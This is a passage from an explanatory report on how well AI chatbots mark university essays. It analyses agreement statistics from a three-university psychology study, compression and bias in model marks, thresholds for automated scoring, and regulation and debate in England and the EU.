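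Uto warns that a shared bias can make the real limit lower than the calculated one. PRMSE has the same weakness. The chatbot that measured only quality would have a PRMSE of 0.75, while one that shared the markers' preference for long essays would have a PRMSE of 1. The correction removes random error but not shared bias, so the objection that agreement is the wrong test still stands.

Chatbots can share errors as well. Corsi and colleagues found that their three models' marks still correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.78 after allowing for the human mark. They took this to mean that the models make the same mistakes, which would explain why averaging the three helped little. But accurate models' marks would also correlate in this way if the human marks were unreliable, because they would all reflect real qualities that the marker had missed. A second, independent human mark would help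 show which explanation is right. If the models' shared judgement predicted the second marker's mark better than the first marker's mark did alone, at least some of that judgement would reflect qualities that other markers also see.

### Studies with one human mark per essay

Most studies of university essays have only one human mark for each essay. They can still show whether a chatbot marks more harshly than the human markers on average, because random errors largely cancel out over many essays. They can also compare chatbots or prompts on the same essays. Loukina and colleagues note that correcting for human error makes no difference to such comparisons, since every system is compared with the same marks.

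A high correlation with a single mark is also good evidence that the chatbot ranks essays much as markers in general would. If the errors are independent, random error in the human marks can only lower the correlation, so the correlation with true scores is at least as high. This doesn't hold if one person marked every essay and also supplied the marked examples in the prompt, because the chatbot may have picked up that person's tastes.

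Compression is harder to judge from single marks, because human error exaggerates it. Essays with very high marks are more likely to have had an error in their favour. With a reliability of 0.60, essays marked ten above average have true scores that average only six above it. A perfect chatbot would therefore appear to mark the best essays down and the weakest up. In the three-university study, the chatbots' marks rose by only 2.5 to 3 for every ten-mark rise in the human mark. If the human marks were as reliable as those in Laming's study, a perfect chatbot's marks would have risen by about five to seven, so the compression is probably real but less severe than it looks.

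A low correlation with a single human mark per essay is the hardest result to interpret, because without outside evidence of how reliable the marks are, it cannot show how much of the disagreement is due to the chatbot. In a review of research on marking reliability, Meadows and Billington argue that exam boards should routinely report reliability statistics alongside grades. Studies of chatbots need these statistics just as much.

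Even a small amount of double marking would help. If two people marked the same 60 essays and their marks correlated at 0.60, the 95% confidence interval for their reliability would run from about 0.41 to 0.74. Correcting a chatbot's correlation of 0.45 for the markers' errors would then give a figure between 0.52 and 0.70, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.45. With no double marking, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

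## Whether agreement found in one university holds in another

Studies of chatbot marking usually differ in their essays, prompts, models and markers, so when one reports a QWK of 0.8 and another 0.2, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. The psychology study by Corsi and colleagues comes closest to separating these factors, because it used the same models and nearly the same prompts on work from three universities. If agreement depended only on the chatbot, it should have been similar at all three.

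### The same models at three universities

The 761 assignments comprised 133 exam essays from Cambridge, 456 pieces of coursework from Manchester Metropolitan and 172 assignments from Nottingham. They came from 125 volunteers, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the first results in May 2026. Each student contributed about six assignments on average, and the same student's assignments probably tend to get similar marks, so the study contains less independent evidence than 761 assignments from different students would. Its confidence intervals treat every assignment as independent, so they may be a little too narrow.

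Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments to choose one prompt for each model, then tested the models on the other 608. Within a model's prompt, the only changes between universities were the university's name, its criteria and the share of earlier work in each degree class. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, with the average of their three marks:

| | QWK | rho | MAE | RMSE | Bias |
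|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cambridge (106 assignments)** | | | | | |
| Claude | 0.493 | 0.631 | 6.3 | 8.2 | −4.2 |
| Gemini | 0.484 | 0.579 | 5.1 | 7.5 | −1.1 |
| GPT | 0.609 | 0.671 | 5.0 | 7.3 | −2.6 |
| Average of the three | 0.616 | 0.679 | 5.2 | 7.3 | −2.7 |
| **Manchester Metropolitan (364)** | | | | | |
| Claude | 0.334 | 0.433 | 8.3 | 10.6 | −3.4 |
| Gemini | 0.318 | 0.351 | 8.6 | 10.9 | −1.8 |
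| GPT | 0.282 | 0.336 | 8.5 | 10.9 | −2.8 |
| Average of the three | 0.345 | 0.393 | 8.3 | 10.5 | −2.7 |
| **Nottingham (138)** | | | | | |
| Claude | 0.409 | 0.456 | 5.9 | 7.6 | −3.7 |
| Gemini | 0.378 | 0.436 | 5.1 | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT | 0.345 | 0.430 | 5.7 | 7.6 | −2.9 |
| Average of the three | 0.415 | 0.481 | 5.3 | 6.9 | −2.5 |

The best quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Nottingham figure came from an average that gave more weight to the more accurate models.

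The models' RMSEs are less impressive when compared with that of a program that gives every assignment the university's average human mark. The program's RMSE would equal the SD of the human marks, which was 9.0 at Cambridge, 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan and 7.0 at Nottingham. All three models had lower RMSEs than the program at Cambridge, but only barely lower at Manchester Metropolitan. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT had higher RMSEs than the program, partly because their marks were about three or four points too low.

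GPT's ranking of the work agreed best with the human marks at Cambridge, and Claude's did at the other two universities, but the evidence that the models' order really changes between universities is uneven. GPT led Claude at Cambridge by only 0.04 in rho, which could easily be chance with 106 assignments. Claude's lead at Manchester Metropolitan was 0.10 on 364 assignments, which is harder to attribute to chance.

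The models' severity was much more consistent across universities than their ability to rank the work. Each model's bias changed by no more than one mark from one university to another. Someone who had seen only the Cambridge results could have predicted fairly well how severe each model would be at Nottingham, but would have expected it to rank the work much better than it did. Corsi and colleagues' claim that validation done elsewhere "licenses nothing locally" is therefore too strong. The prompts included the distribution of marks at each university, which may have helped to keep the models' average marks close to the human averages.

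### Equal errors and unequal kappas

Cambridge and Nottingham had the same MAE but very different QWKs. These figures are for the weighted average of the three models:

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of the human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| MAE | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| rho | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.390 |
| QWK | 0.607 | 0.420 | 0.344 |
| Normalised QWK | 0.719 | 0.490 | 0.423 |

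A typical miss of five marks does more damage to QWK at Nottingham, where the assignments are closer together.

Normalised QWK is QWK divided by the highest value it could have reached with the same two sets of marks. That maximum is the QWK when both sets are sorted from lowest to highest and paired in that order. The imaginary chatbot B, which ranked essays perfectly but compressed its marks, had a QWK of 0.55. Its marks were already in the right order, so 0.55 was also its maximum and its normalised QWK is 1. Chatbot A, which was always ten marks too severe, also gets 1. Chatbot C's marks had the same mean and spread as the human ones and differed only in order, so its maximum was 1 and its normalised QWK stays at 0.755.

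Normalising QWK removes the penalty for severity and compression but keeps the penalty for bad ranking. Claude's marks at Cambridge were so low and so bunched that even a perfect ranking would have given a QWK of only about 0.73. Its ordinary QWK there was 0.493, and its normalised QWK was 0.672. Normalising widens the gap between Cambridge and Nottingham from 0.19 to 0.23, so the gap came from ranking, not severity or compression.

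The way Corsi and colleagues calculated QWK slightly inflates agreement at Cambridge. They measured each disagreement in steps along the list of marks in use, not in marks. Cambridge permits few marks at the ends of the scale, so a large error on an outstanding essay may count as only a step or two. Calculating QWK from Gemini's RMSE, bias and spread at Cambridge gives about 0.43, compared with the published 0.48. The same calculation for Claude at Nottingham gives 0.40, compared with the published 0.41. Cambridge would still have the highest agreement, since its rank correlations were also the highest.

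### Why Manchester Metropolitan was different

The later paper by Corsi and colleagues largely overturns the suggestion, made in the University of Cambridge's announcement, that the range of grades explained the differences between universities. The suggestion was reasonable, since all three models were most accurate on middling work and a university with more Firsts and fails should therefore see larger errors. But the announcement described the range as narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, while the paper's figures show that it was narrowest at Nottingham.

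The models' mean absolute error (MAE) differed by 3.1 marks between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. If both universities had the same share of work in each of four bands (below 50, the 50s, the 60s, and 70 or above), the gap would still be 2.7 marks. Different shares of strong and weak work therefore accounted for only 0.4 marks of the gap, or 12%. The rest arose because the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on work in the same band. In the 60s, for instance, the MAE was 5.4 marks there and 2.4 at Cambridge.

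The same method shows that the equal MAEs at Cambridge and Nottingham were a coincidence. Nottingham had more work in the bands where the models do well, which lowered its MAE by 0.72 marks. Within bands the models were less accurate there, which raised it by 0.78.

A wide range of grades should have raised the correlations. If the models had responded to differences in human marks exactly as they did at Cambridge, with the same scatter, the standard adjustment for range would predict a correlation of about 0.58 at Nottingham and 0.75 at Manchester Metropolitan. This adjustment treats rho as if it were Pearson's r. The actual correlations were 0.48 and 0.39. Chance could explain the shortfall at Nottingham, which had 138 assignments, but not the larger one at Manchester Metropolitan.

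Less reliable human marks at Manchester Metropolitan might explain some of the fall from 0.68 to 0.39. To explain all of it, those marks would need to be about a third as reliable as Cambridge's. Their reliability could then be no higher than 0.33, which is lower than any figure in Laming's study of university exams. Corsi and colleagues could not check how reliable the marks were because each assignment had only one human mark.

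The type of work is another possible explanation, because every Cambridge assignment was an exam essay and every Manchester Metropolitan one was coursework. An apparent difference between universities could be a difference between exams and coursework, which might also appear within a single department. This study has no data that would separate the two. Within Manchester Metropolitan's coursework, the size of the errors was similar for essays, reports, case studies and reflective writing, but severity differed. The averaged models marked research and lab reports 6.0 marks too low and coursework essays 1.4 marks too low. This difference within one department was larger than the difference in severity between the universities.

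### Compression in practice

At all three universities, the models gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few:

| Human mark | Average error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above (a First) | −11.9 |

A student who lost 11.9 marks from a 75 would drop from a solid First to a low upper second.

Corsi and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating each model's marks to the human marks. For each one-point rise in the human mark, Claude's mark rose by an average of 0.30 points, Gemini's by 0.27 and GPT's by 0.25. These slopes overstate the compression, because an imperfect correlation also pulls the slope below 1. If Claude's marks had been spread as widely as the markers', its slope would still have been only about 0.48.

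The study also reports that the human mark accounts for 62–69% of the variation in the models' errors. Much of this is arithmetic. The error is the model's mark minus the human mark, so a higher human mark gives a lower error. If a program gave everyone 60, the human mark would account for all of the variation in its errors.

The ratio of the chatbot's SD to the human SD is clearer evidence of compression. It was below 1 for every model at every university, from 0.46 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.83 for Claude at Nottingham. But human marking error also lowers the ratio, because it adds to the spread of the human marks. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.60, a chatbot that gave every assignment its true score would have a ratio of √0.60, or 0.77. By that standard, Claude hardly compressed the Nottingham marks, while Gemini severely compressed the Cambridge marks.

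Some prompts warned that language models tend to squeeze marks into a narrow middle range, and told the model to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. This warning did not improve any model's accuracy. It increased Claude's average error by 0.21 marks and made Claude and GPT slightly more severe, though both were already too severe.

The team then tried correcting the marks afterwards, using the 153 assignments to work out each correction and the other 608 to test it. This is what happened to Claude's marks:

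| Claude's marks | QWK | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| With 3.9 added to each | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Adjusted to the human mean and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding a constant to Claude's marks is easy, and it improved both QWK and MAE. The corrected marks did better on both than the uncorrected average of the three models, which had a QWK of 0.414 and an MAE of 7.1. GPT's MAE fell by about 0.37 marks with its own constant, while Gemini, which had the least bias, did not reliably improve.

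Stretching the marks raised Claude's QWK further but left its MAE worse than with no correction, as expected from the algebra when correlations are imperfect. Compared with adding a constant alone, stretching raised the QWK of the models' weighted average by 0.043 and its MAE by 1.15 marks. Whether a university would adopt the correction therefore depends on which of the two measures it uses.

### The best prompt for each model

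This table gives each model's RMSE with the worst and best of the 27 prompts on the 153 assignments, and with the best prompt on the other 608:

| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Best prompt on the other 608 | Contents of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11.68 | 10.45 | 9.6 | No rubric; choose a degree class, then a mark within it |
| Gemini | 11.86 | 8.58 | 9.5 | No rubric; judge each criterion, then combine |
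| GPT | 9.47 | 8.76 | 9.6 | Condensed rubric; warning about compression; judge each criterion, then combine |

No prompt was best for all three models. The full rubric helped none of them, and the three best prompts had only one feature in common, which was that they gave the share of earlier work in each degree class. Across all the prompts, that information cut Claude's and Gemini's average errors by nearly half a mark. It did not improve GPT's accuracy, and it lowered GPT's marks by 0.9 on average. Gemini was by far the most sensitive to the wording, and its best and worst RMSE differed by more than three marks. GPT hardly responded to any change.

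The evidence that the best prompt also depends on the university is weaker. Choosing prompts separately for each university would have changed seven of the nine choices. Gemini's best prompt for Cambridge contained the full rubric, although including the rubric raised Gemini's errors overall. But that choice rested on 27 assignments, and many of the prompts performed almost identically, so their order could easily change by chance. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore chose prompts using work from all three universities together.

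Gemini's best RMSE was almost two marks lower than Claude's on the 153 assignments, but the gap was only 0.1 on the other 608. A department that tested both models on 153 pieces of its own work, which is more than most would test, could therefore have chosen Gemini for an advantage that did not hold for later work.

### Marking again, and averaging several models

Each model largely repeated its errors when it marked the same assignment again. The team had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The standard deviation of an assignment's five marks was typically 0.05 for Claude, 0.01 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT. Claude and Gemini almost always gave an assignment the same degree class each time, but GPT changed it at least once for 13% of the assignments. Averaging one model's repeated marks would therefore have done almost nothing to reduce its errors. The team had set the models' temperature,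 which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. Teachers who use a chatbot's ordinary website may see more variation, as Kay and colleagues did with bioscience essays.

Averaging different models' marks works only if the models make different mistakes. The three models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so averaging should cut the RMSE by about 3%, compared with about 42% if the errors had been unrelated and of similar size. The RMSE across all three universities fell by about that much, from 9.5 or 9.6 for single models to 9.3. None of the four ways of combining marks that the team tried was reliably better than the best single model at each university. The plain average is still useful because it came close to the best model at every university, and using it doesn't require knowing which model that is.

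All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues calculated for unrelated errors. Errors in the human marks probably account for some of this overlap. But the models did resemble one another closely, and their agreement was no guide to accuracy. It was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the markers. (Work varied most there, and the statistic for agreement between models rises with variation, so the contrast is a little less striking than it sounds.)

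Models that agreed closely with each other did not always choose the same degree class. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the first report from the project behind the study, found that all three models chose the same class for only 56% of the work.

### Length, vocabulary and long sentences

To see what the marks depended on, the team measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary, readability scores and spelling errors. They combined these into six broader measures and used them, along with the university, to predict the marks. The predictions accounted for 38.5% of the variance in the averaged chatbot marks but only 11.1% in the human marks. For marks from individual chatbots, they accounted for between 32% and 37%.

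Those percentages include differences between the universities' average marks, which have nothing to do with style. Judging by the published averages and spreads, these differences account for about 12 of the 38.5 percentage points for the chatbots' marks and 4 of the 11.1 for the human marks, leaving about 26% and 7% for the surface features. Random error in the human marks, such as the effect of a marker's tiredness, also lowers the human figure, because no feature of an essay can predict it. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.60, correcting for this error would raise the 7% to about 12%. Surface features would still predict the chatbots' marks about twice as well as they predict the markers' judgement.

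Length and the amount of information were the strongest predictors of both chatbot and human marks, and a rich vocabulary raised both. Sentence complexity was the only feature that appeared to matter for one and not the other. It went with higher chatbot marks but had no detectable link to human marks. This difference is uncertain, because the estimate for human marks is so imprecise that an effect about as large as the one for chatbot marks remains possible.

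The pattern did not hold at every university either. At Manchester Metropolitan, 29 of the 33 features were more closely related to the averaged chatbot marks than to the human marks. The figure was 27 at Cambridge but only 14 at Nottingham. A university worried that chatbots reward style would need to check its own students' work, and might find a smaller problem than the pooled figures suggest.

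### Marked examples and newer models

Corsi and colleagues gave the models no marked essays to imitate. They argue that including examples would have made the study a test of those examples, and that teachers who try chatbots mostly do without them. Both points are fair, but the study therefore didn't try the remedy that worked best in Duolingo's test. It is uncertain whether examples would work as well on university essays. Kay and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 human marks for the bioscience essays, and the chatbots' marks were still compressed. Averaged over the seven criteria, the SD of the chatbots' marks was 4.0 to 4.7 marks smaller than the markers' with this help, but only 2.9 to 3.5 smaller when the chatbots marked each essay in a separate chat with just the rubric.

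The models are also out of date. They marked the work in March 2026, and newer versions have since replaced all three. Even then, Gemini 3 Flash was not Google's most capable model, but the team needed one that could mark the whole collection without hitting usage limits. The team has published all the marks but not the assignments, because the students agreed only to this project's use of their work. Other researchers therefore cannot simply repeat the test with better models.

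### Other subjects and other tests

Agreement can vary more between tasks than it did between the three universities in the psychology study. Yeadon and colleagues found rank correlations with human marks close to zero for physics essays, but on other work from a physics degree they were above 0.6 for 771 answers to Durham exam questions and above 0.83 for 1,400 scientific plots. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the exam answers, so students' scripts might give different results. On school and textbook questions, supplying the official solution made the models more accurate, whereas supplying the full rubric in the psychology study did not. This is probably because a worked solution shows what a right answer contains, while a rubric only describes good work in general terms.

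Severity can also change from topic to topic. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) examined 3,041 student answers in higher education that instructors had marked. All three models' marks had similar correlations with the instructors' marks, at 0.79 to 0.82. But the marks from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, were 1.16 points too low on questions about software architecture and 0.32 too high on those about Spring Boot, a programming tool. Adding a constant to correct its software architecture marks would have made its Spring Boot marks worse.

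A much wider British trial is under way. *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, from Jisc, a technology body for British education, describes a year-long pilot of AI marking tools involving 38 colleges and universities. The early findings came from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations, according to Jisc's *Insights from the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2026). These methods can show how staff get on with the tools, but not whether the tools' marks agree with human marks equally well at each institution.

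Marks can differ more between models than between human markers. On the ASAP school essays, Sunkavalli found that two trained markers' averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the marking scale, while the most severe and most generous models were 15–33% of the scale apart. Marks also shifted between versions of the same model. A university that corrects a chatbot's bias by adding a constant would therefore have to measure the bias again after every upgrade.

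## How much agreement is enough, and for what use

A university that has measured how closely a chatbot agrees with its markers still has to decide whether that is close enough. Testing companies faced the same decision with scoring engines and settled on a few numerical limits. These limits are a reasonable starting point, but a chatbot accurate enough to comment on a draft may be far too inaccurate to decide a degree class.

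### The testing industry's limits

The usual limits come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the three in wide use:

| Statistic | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between the engine's marks and human marks | 0.70 or higher |
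| How far the engine's QWK with a marker falls below two markers' QWK with each other | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference | Less than 0.15 |

The standardised mean difference is the bias divided by an SD, either the SD of the human marks or one pooled from the human and chatbot marks. If the SD is 10 marks, the limit allows a bias of 1.5 marks in either direction. Williamson and colleagues also want developers to repeat several comparisons for each group of students.

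That is hard with small groups. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, applied the framework to the PERSUADE essays, which include details of each pupil's background. The test set had 914 essays by pupils learning English but only 73 by American Indian and Alaskan Native pupils. If an engine's errors had an SD of 0.7 on this standardised scale, the 95% interval for a group of 73 would extend about 0.16 either side of the estimate, which is more than the limit.

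None of the models in the three-university psychology study reached a QWK of 0.70 at any university. If we use the SD of the human marks, Gemini would meet the limit on bias at Cambridge and Nottingham and narrowly miss it at Manchester Metropolitan, while Claude and GPT would miss it at all three. Nobody can check the second limit, because each assignment had only one human mark.

### Why 0.70

According to Casabianca and colleagues, the limit is 0.70 because its square is about a half. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of marks that the other can account for, so an engine at the limit accounts for about half the variation in the human marks. But this reasoning leaves out the harm a wrong mark does to a student.

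A chatbot can meet the QWK limit of 0.70 and still make large errors. If the chatbot's marks and the human marks have the same mean and an SD of 10, a QWK of 0.70 corresponds to an RMSE of 7.7 marks, which is large given that most British degree classes are only ten marks wide.

Whether a chatbot passes also depends on how much the essays' marks vary. With the spreads found in the psychology study, a chatbot with an RMSE of 7 whose marks had the same mean and spread as the human marks would have a QWK of 0.80 at Manchester Metropolitan, just under 0.70 at Cambridge and 0.50 at Nottingham. It would pass only at Manchester Metropolitan, even though its errors were the same size at all three universities.

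Unreliable human marks make the first limit too hard to meet and the second too easy. If the reliability of the human marks is below 0.49, even a perfect chatbot would miss 0.70. Two markers' rankings of the Durham physics scripts correlated at only about 0.05, so a chatbot that marked at random would probably come within 0.10 of that correlation.

ETS's guidelines, which Ofqual summarises, set no single threshold but expect each testing programme to justify one that suits its test and the use of its marks. Williamson and colleagues proposed their limits for engines that check a human marker or contribute a mark alongside a human's, and noted that "more stringent criteria may be advisable" for a sole marker. A QWK of 0.70 therefore does little to justify letting a chatbot mark alone. Verbal labels are looser still. Li and colleagues use a version of the Landis and Koch bands in which "good"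 agreement starts at 0.61.

Casabianca and colleagues also found a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no bias, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. The QWK and PRMSE can't both describe the same marks, so this case isn't strong evidence against relying on QWK. With no bias, a QWK of 0.86 implies an R² of at least 0.43, and PRMSE should be at least as high. The two figures may have come from different samples of answers, or one from rounded marks and the other from unrounded ones.

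PRMSE has no accepted threshold of its own. To look for one, Casabianca and colleagues took a question from a school English test, made the engine's marks for it worse in controlled steps and calculated pupils' final scores each time. They propose guidelines that depend on the length and stakes of the test. The question they used was worth 2 points out of 43, so an error on it could affect the final result much less than an error on an essay that counts for half a module.

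### An essay worth 68 and a boundary at 70

Suppose a chatbot has an RMSE of 7 and no bias, and it marks an essay whose human mark is 68. A First starts at 70. The chatbot will award a First if its error is +2 or more, which is 2/7 = 0.29 of an SD above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 39% of the time. The chance depends on how far the human mark is from the boundary and on the size of the errors:

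| Human mark | Chance of a First, RMSE 7 | Chance of a First, RMSE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 44% | 39% |
| 68 | 39% | 28% |
| 65 | 24% | 8% |
| 60 | 8% | 0.2% |

Halving the errors almost removes the risk of wrongly awarding a First to an essay worth 60, but not to one worth 68. Reducing that risk to 5% for the essay worth 68 would require an RMSE of about 1.2 marks, far lower than any chatbot or human marker achieves. If human marks have a mean of 60, an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.60, a second marker would give a First to about a quarter of the essays that the first marker gave 68. Universities therefore need a way to handle borderline work, whether a person or a chatbot marks it.

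Chatbots compress the range of marks, so they tend to mark the best essays too low. In the psychology study, the models marked Firsts 11.9 marks too low on average. If the errors had a standard deviation of 7 marks around that average, an essay worth 75 would miss a First about 84% of the time.

The essay's weight in the module also matters. If it counts for a quarter of the module mark and the student has 68 on everything else, the chatbot's error moves the module mark by only a quarter as much, and the chance of crossing the boundary falls from 39% to about 13%.

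On a draft, the difference between 68 and 71 is almost harmless. The student can see from either mark that the essay is close to a First and would get much the same advice on improving it, and nothing goes on their record. A larger error could still mislead the student, but with an RMSE of 7, only about one essay in twenty would be out by 14 marks or more.

### Four uses for a chatbot's mark

| Use | What an error does | What to look at first |
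|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a draft | Directs the student to the wrong weakness | Correlation with human marks on each criterion |
| A check on a marker | Misses a marker's mistake or wastes a second marking | Spread of the differences, once any bias is removed |
| One of two marks | Moves the final mark by half the error | Whether the combined mark correlates better with another marker's |
| The only mark | Goes straight to the student | Share of essays given the wrong grade, by grade band |

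When a chatbot gives feedback, agreement on the overall mark is of little use, because its marks for single criteria can be much further from the human marks, as they were on the bioscience essays. A teacher should check that the chatbot finds the same strengths and weaknesses as a human marker would, and that its comments are correct.

When a chatbot is used to check a human marker, both mark the essay separately, and a second person marks it only if the two marks are far apart. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) call this a check-score model in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*. If the RMSE is 7 and there is no bias, about 15% of essays would have a gap of ten marks or more and go to a second marker. Compared with having two people mark every essay, that saves about 85% of the second markings, or a little over 40% of all the human marking.

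Bias makes such a check one-sided. If the same chatbot were four marks too severe, the check would query about 20% of essays because the chatbot's mark was much lower than the marker's, but only 2% because it was much higher. Students whose markers had been too harsh would lose most of the check's protection. Subtracting the bias from the chatbot's marks first solves this, as long as someone has measured it recently.

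MSE can mislead when used to judge whether to average a chatbot's mark with a marker's. In the running example, averaging one marker's marks with a constant 60 reduces their RMSE against the true scores from 6.3 to 5.0, although the constant contains no information about the essays. Averaging also halves the spread of the marks, so the share of Firsts drops from about 16% to 2%. A better test is whether adding the chatbot's mark improves the correlation with an independent marker. In a similar test by the GRE researchers, adding e-rater to one reader's score improved the correlation with coursework marks much less than adding a second reader did.

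If the chatbot's mark is the only one, its errors directly affect the student's grade. The trial needs to show how many essays in each band get the wrong grade, and whether the errors affect some groups of students more than others. Ofqual also says that agreement alone is not enough evidence for this use.

Many universities would have a person approve each mark, which is the usual answer in working groups according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). But a person who sees the chatbot's mark first may stick too closely to it, which is called anchoring. The article reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. The label made no difference when the mark was too generous, but when it was too harsh, teachers who thought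 it came from an AI corrected it less and ended up 22% further from the right mark. All three models in the psychology study marked too harshly, so their errors would tend to be the kind that teachers corrected less when the mark was labelled as an AI's.

Ofqual points out that having a human fully review every AI mark also saves no time. It considers parallel marking better in one respect, because a marker who decides on a mark before seeing the chatbot's can't be influenced by it.

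### What a local trial should report

Before the trial, the university should decide what it will use the chatbot for and how many wrong grades it would accept. It should then test the chatbot on its own students' work, because published results vary widely.

The most useful result to publish is the full grid of human and chatbot marks, or a list of the paired marks if the scale is too long for a grid. Other researchers can calculate kappa, MSE and correlation from either, and can see errors that these statistics don't show.

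The bias needs a confidence interval. With 100 essays and an error SD of 7, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 marks either side of the estimate, which is barely precise enough to test a limit of 1.5. Even the direction of the bias is hard to predict from other studies. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a paper that found AI tools were typically too generous, whereas the psychology study found the opposite.

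Estimating the average error in each grade band takes more essays. If 16 of the 100 essays are Firsts, the interval for the average error on Firsts extends about 3.4 marks either side of the estimate. A department can improve these estimates by adding extra Firsts and failing essays, but it should leave the additions out when calculating QWK, because a wider range of marks would raise it.

Two people should mark at least some of the essays without seeing each other's marks or the chatbot's. Otherwise, a department can't tell whether low agreement comes from a poor chatbot or from unreliable human marks, and it can't check how far the chatbot falls short of a second marker.

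The trial report should also give the model's version, the exact prompt, the number of essays that received no usable mark, and how much the marks changed when the chatbot marked the same work again. Schneider and colleagues, cited by Ofqual, recommend checking automated marking of short answers again for every exam, though they admit that this requires human marks for each new question and so removes much of the benefit. Results may also worsen once students know that a chatbot marks their work, because they can start tailoring their writing to it, which Williamson and colleagues think is very likely.

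### Rules in England and the European Union

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker for the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels but not university degrees. It defines an assessor as a person, which excludes chatbots. Ofqual told exam boards about the rule in September 2023, according to Tes' *Exams*. The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves, as Gateway Qualifications explains to its centres in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

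The rule contains no agreement threshold, so even a chatbot with a perfect QWK would break it. Ofqual says in *Using AI in marking* (2026) that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but is promising for training markers and checking their work. Exam boards must take account of everything relevant in an answer, and one of Ofqual's concerns is that if nobody can inspect the system, it would be hard to rule out that a mark depended on only the first half.

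The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits AI marking but classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare, but sets no minimum kappa or other agreement threshold. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest, so a university in the EU should check which date is in force.

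### The debate in British universities

Supporters of AI marking mostly argue that it reduces workload. Richard Copeland, a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, agrees that it can save time, although his article *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026) is critical of AI marking. He calculates that marking 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words of feedback on each means reading and writing 85,000 words in total. Supporters also hope that AI will make marks more consistent, which is a fair point given how much human markers disagree.

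Some universities are trying AI-assisted marking with limits. Gordon and Walker (2025), in *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback*, set out rules for a pilot year at the London School of Economics that excluded dissertations on taught courses. At Warwick, Fischer (2025) argues in *How should assessors use AI for marking and feedback?* that universities have concentrated on students' use of AI and mostly overlooked how it could help assessors. Daka (2026), in *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, found that approaches varied across Imperial College London and that staff apparently had no firm guidance.

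Copeland's main objections would remain even if agreement were perfect. Students come to university partly for their teachers' expertise, and feedback is one of the few times a teacher applies it to a student's own work. If a chatbot writes the comments and the teacher barely looks at them, students lose the benefit of that expertise. Copeland also cites research in which students distrusted AI marking, though this distrust might fade if universities published good local trials.

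Jim Dickinson raises a legal objection in the Wonkhe article, published in October. Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but under the Higher Education Act 2004 it cannot consider matters of academic judgement, which it defines as those where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson argues that a student could therefore ask whether an expert formed a view at all or simply approved a chatbot's mark.

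In the case Dickinson describes, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the Office found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool. The Office did not rule there on a university that openly uses AI to mark. The objection is much weaker when a chatbot only checks a marker, because the marker has already read the essay and decided on a mark.
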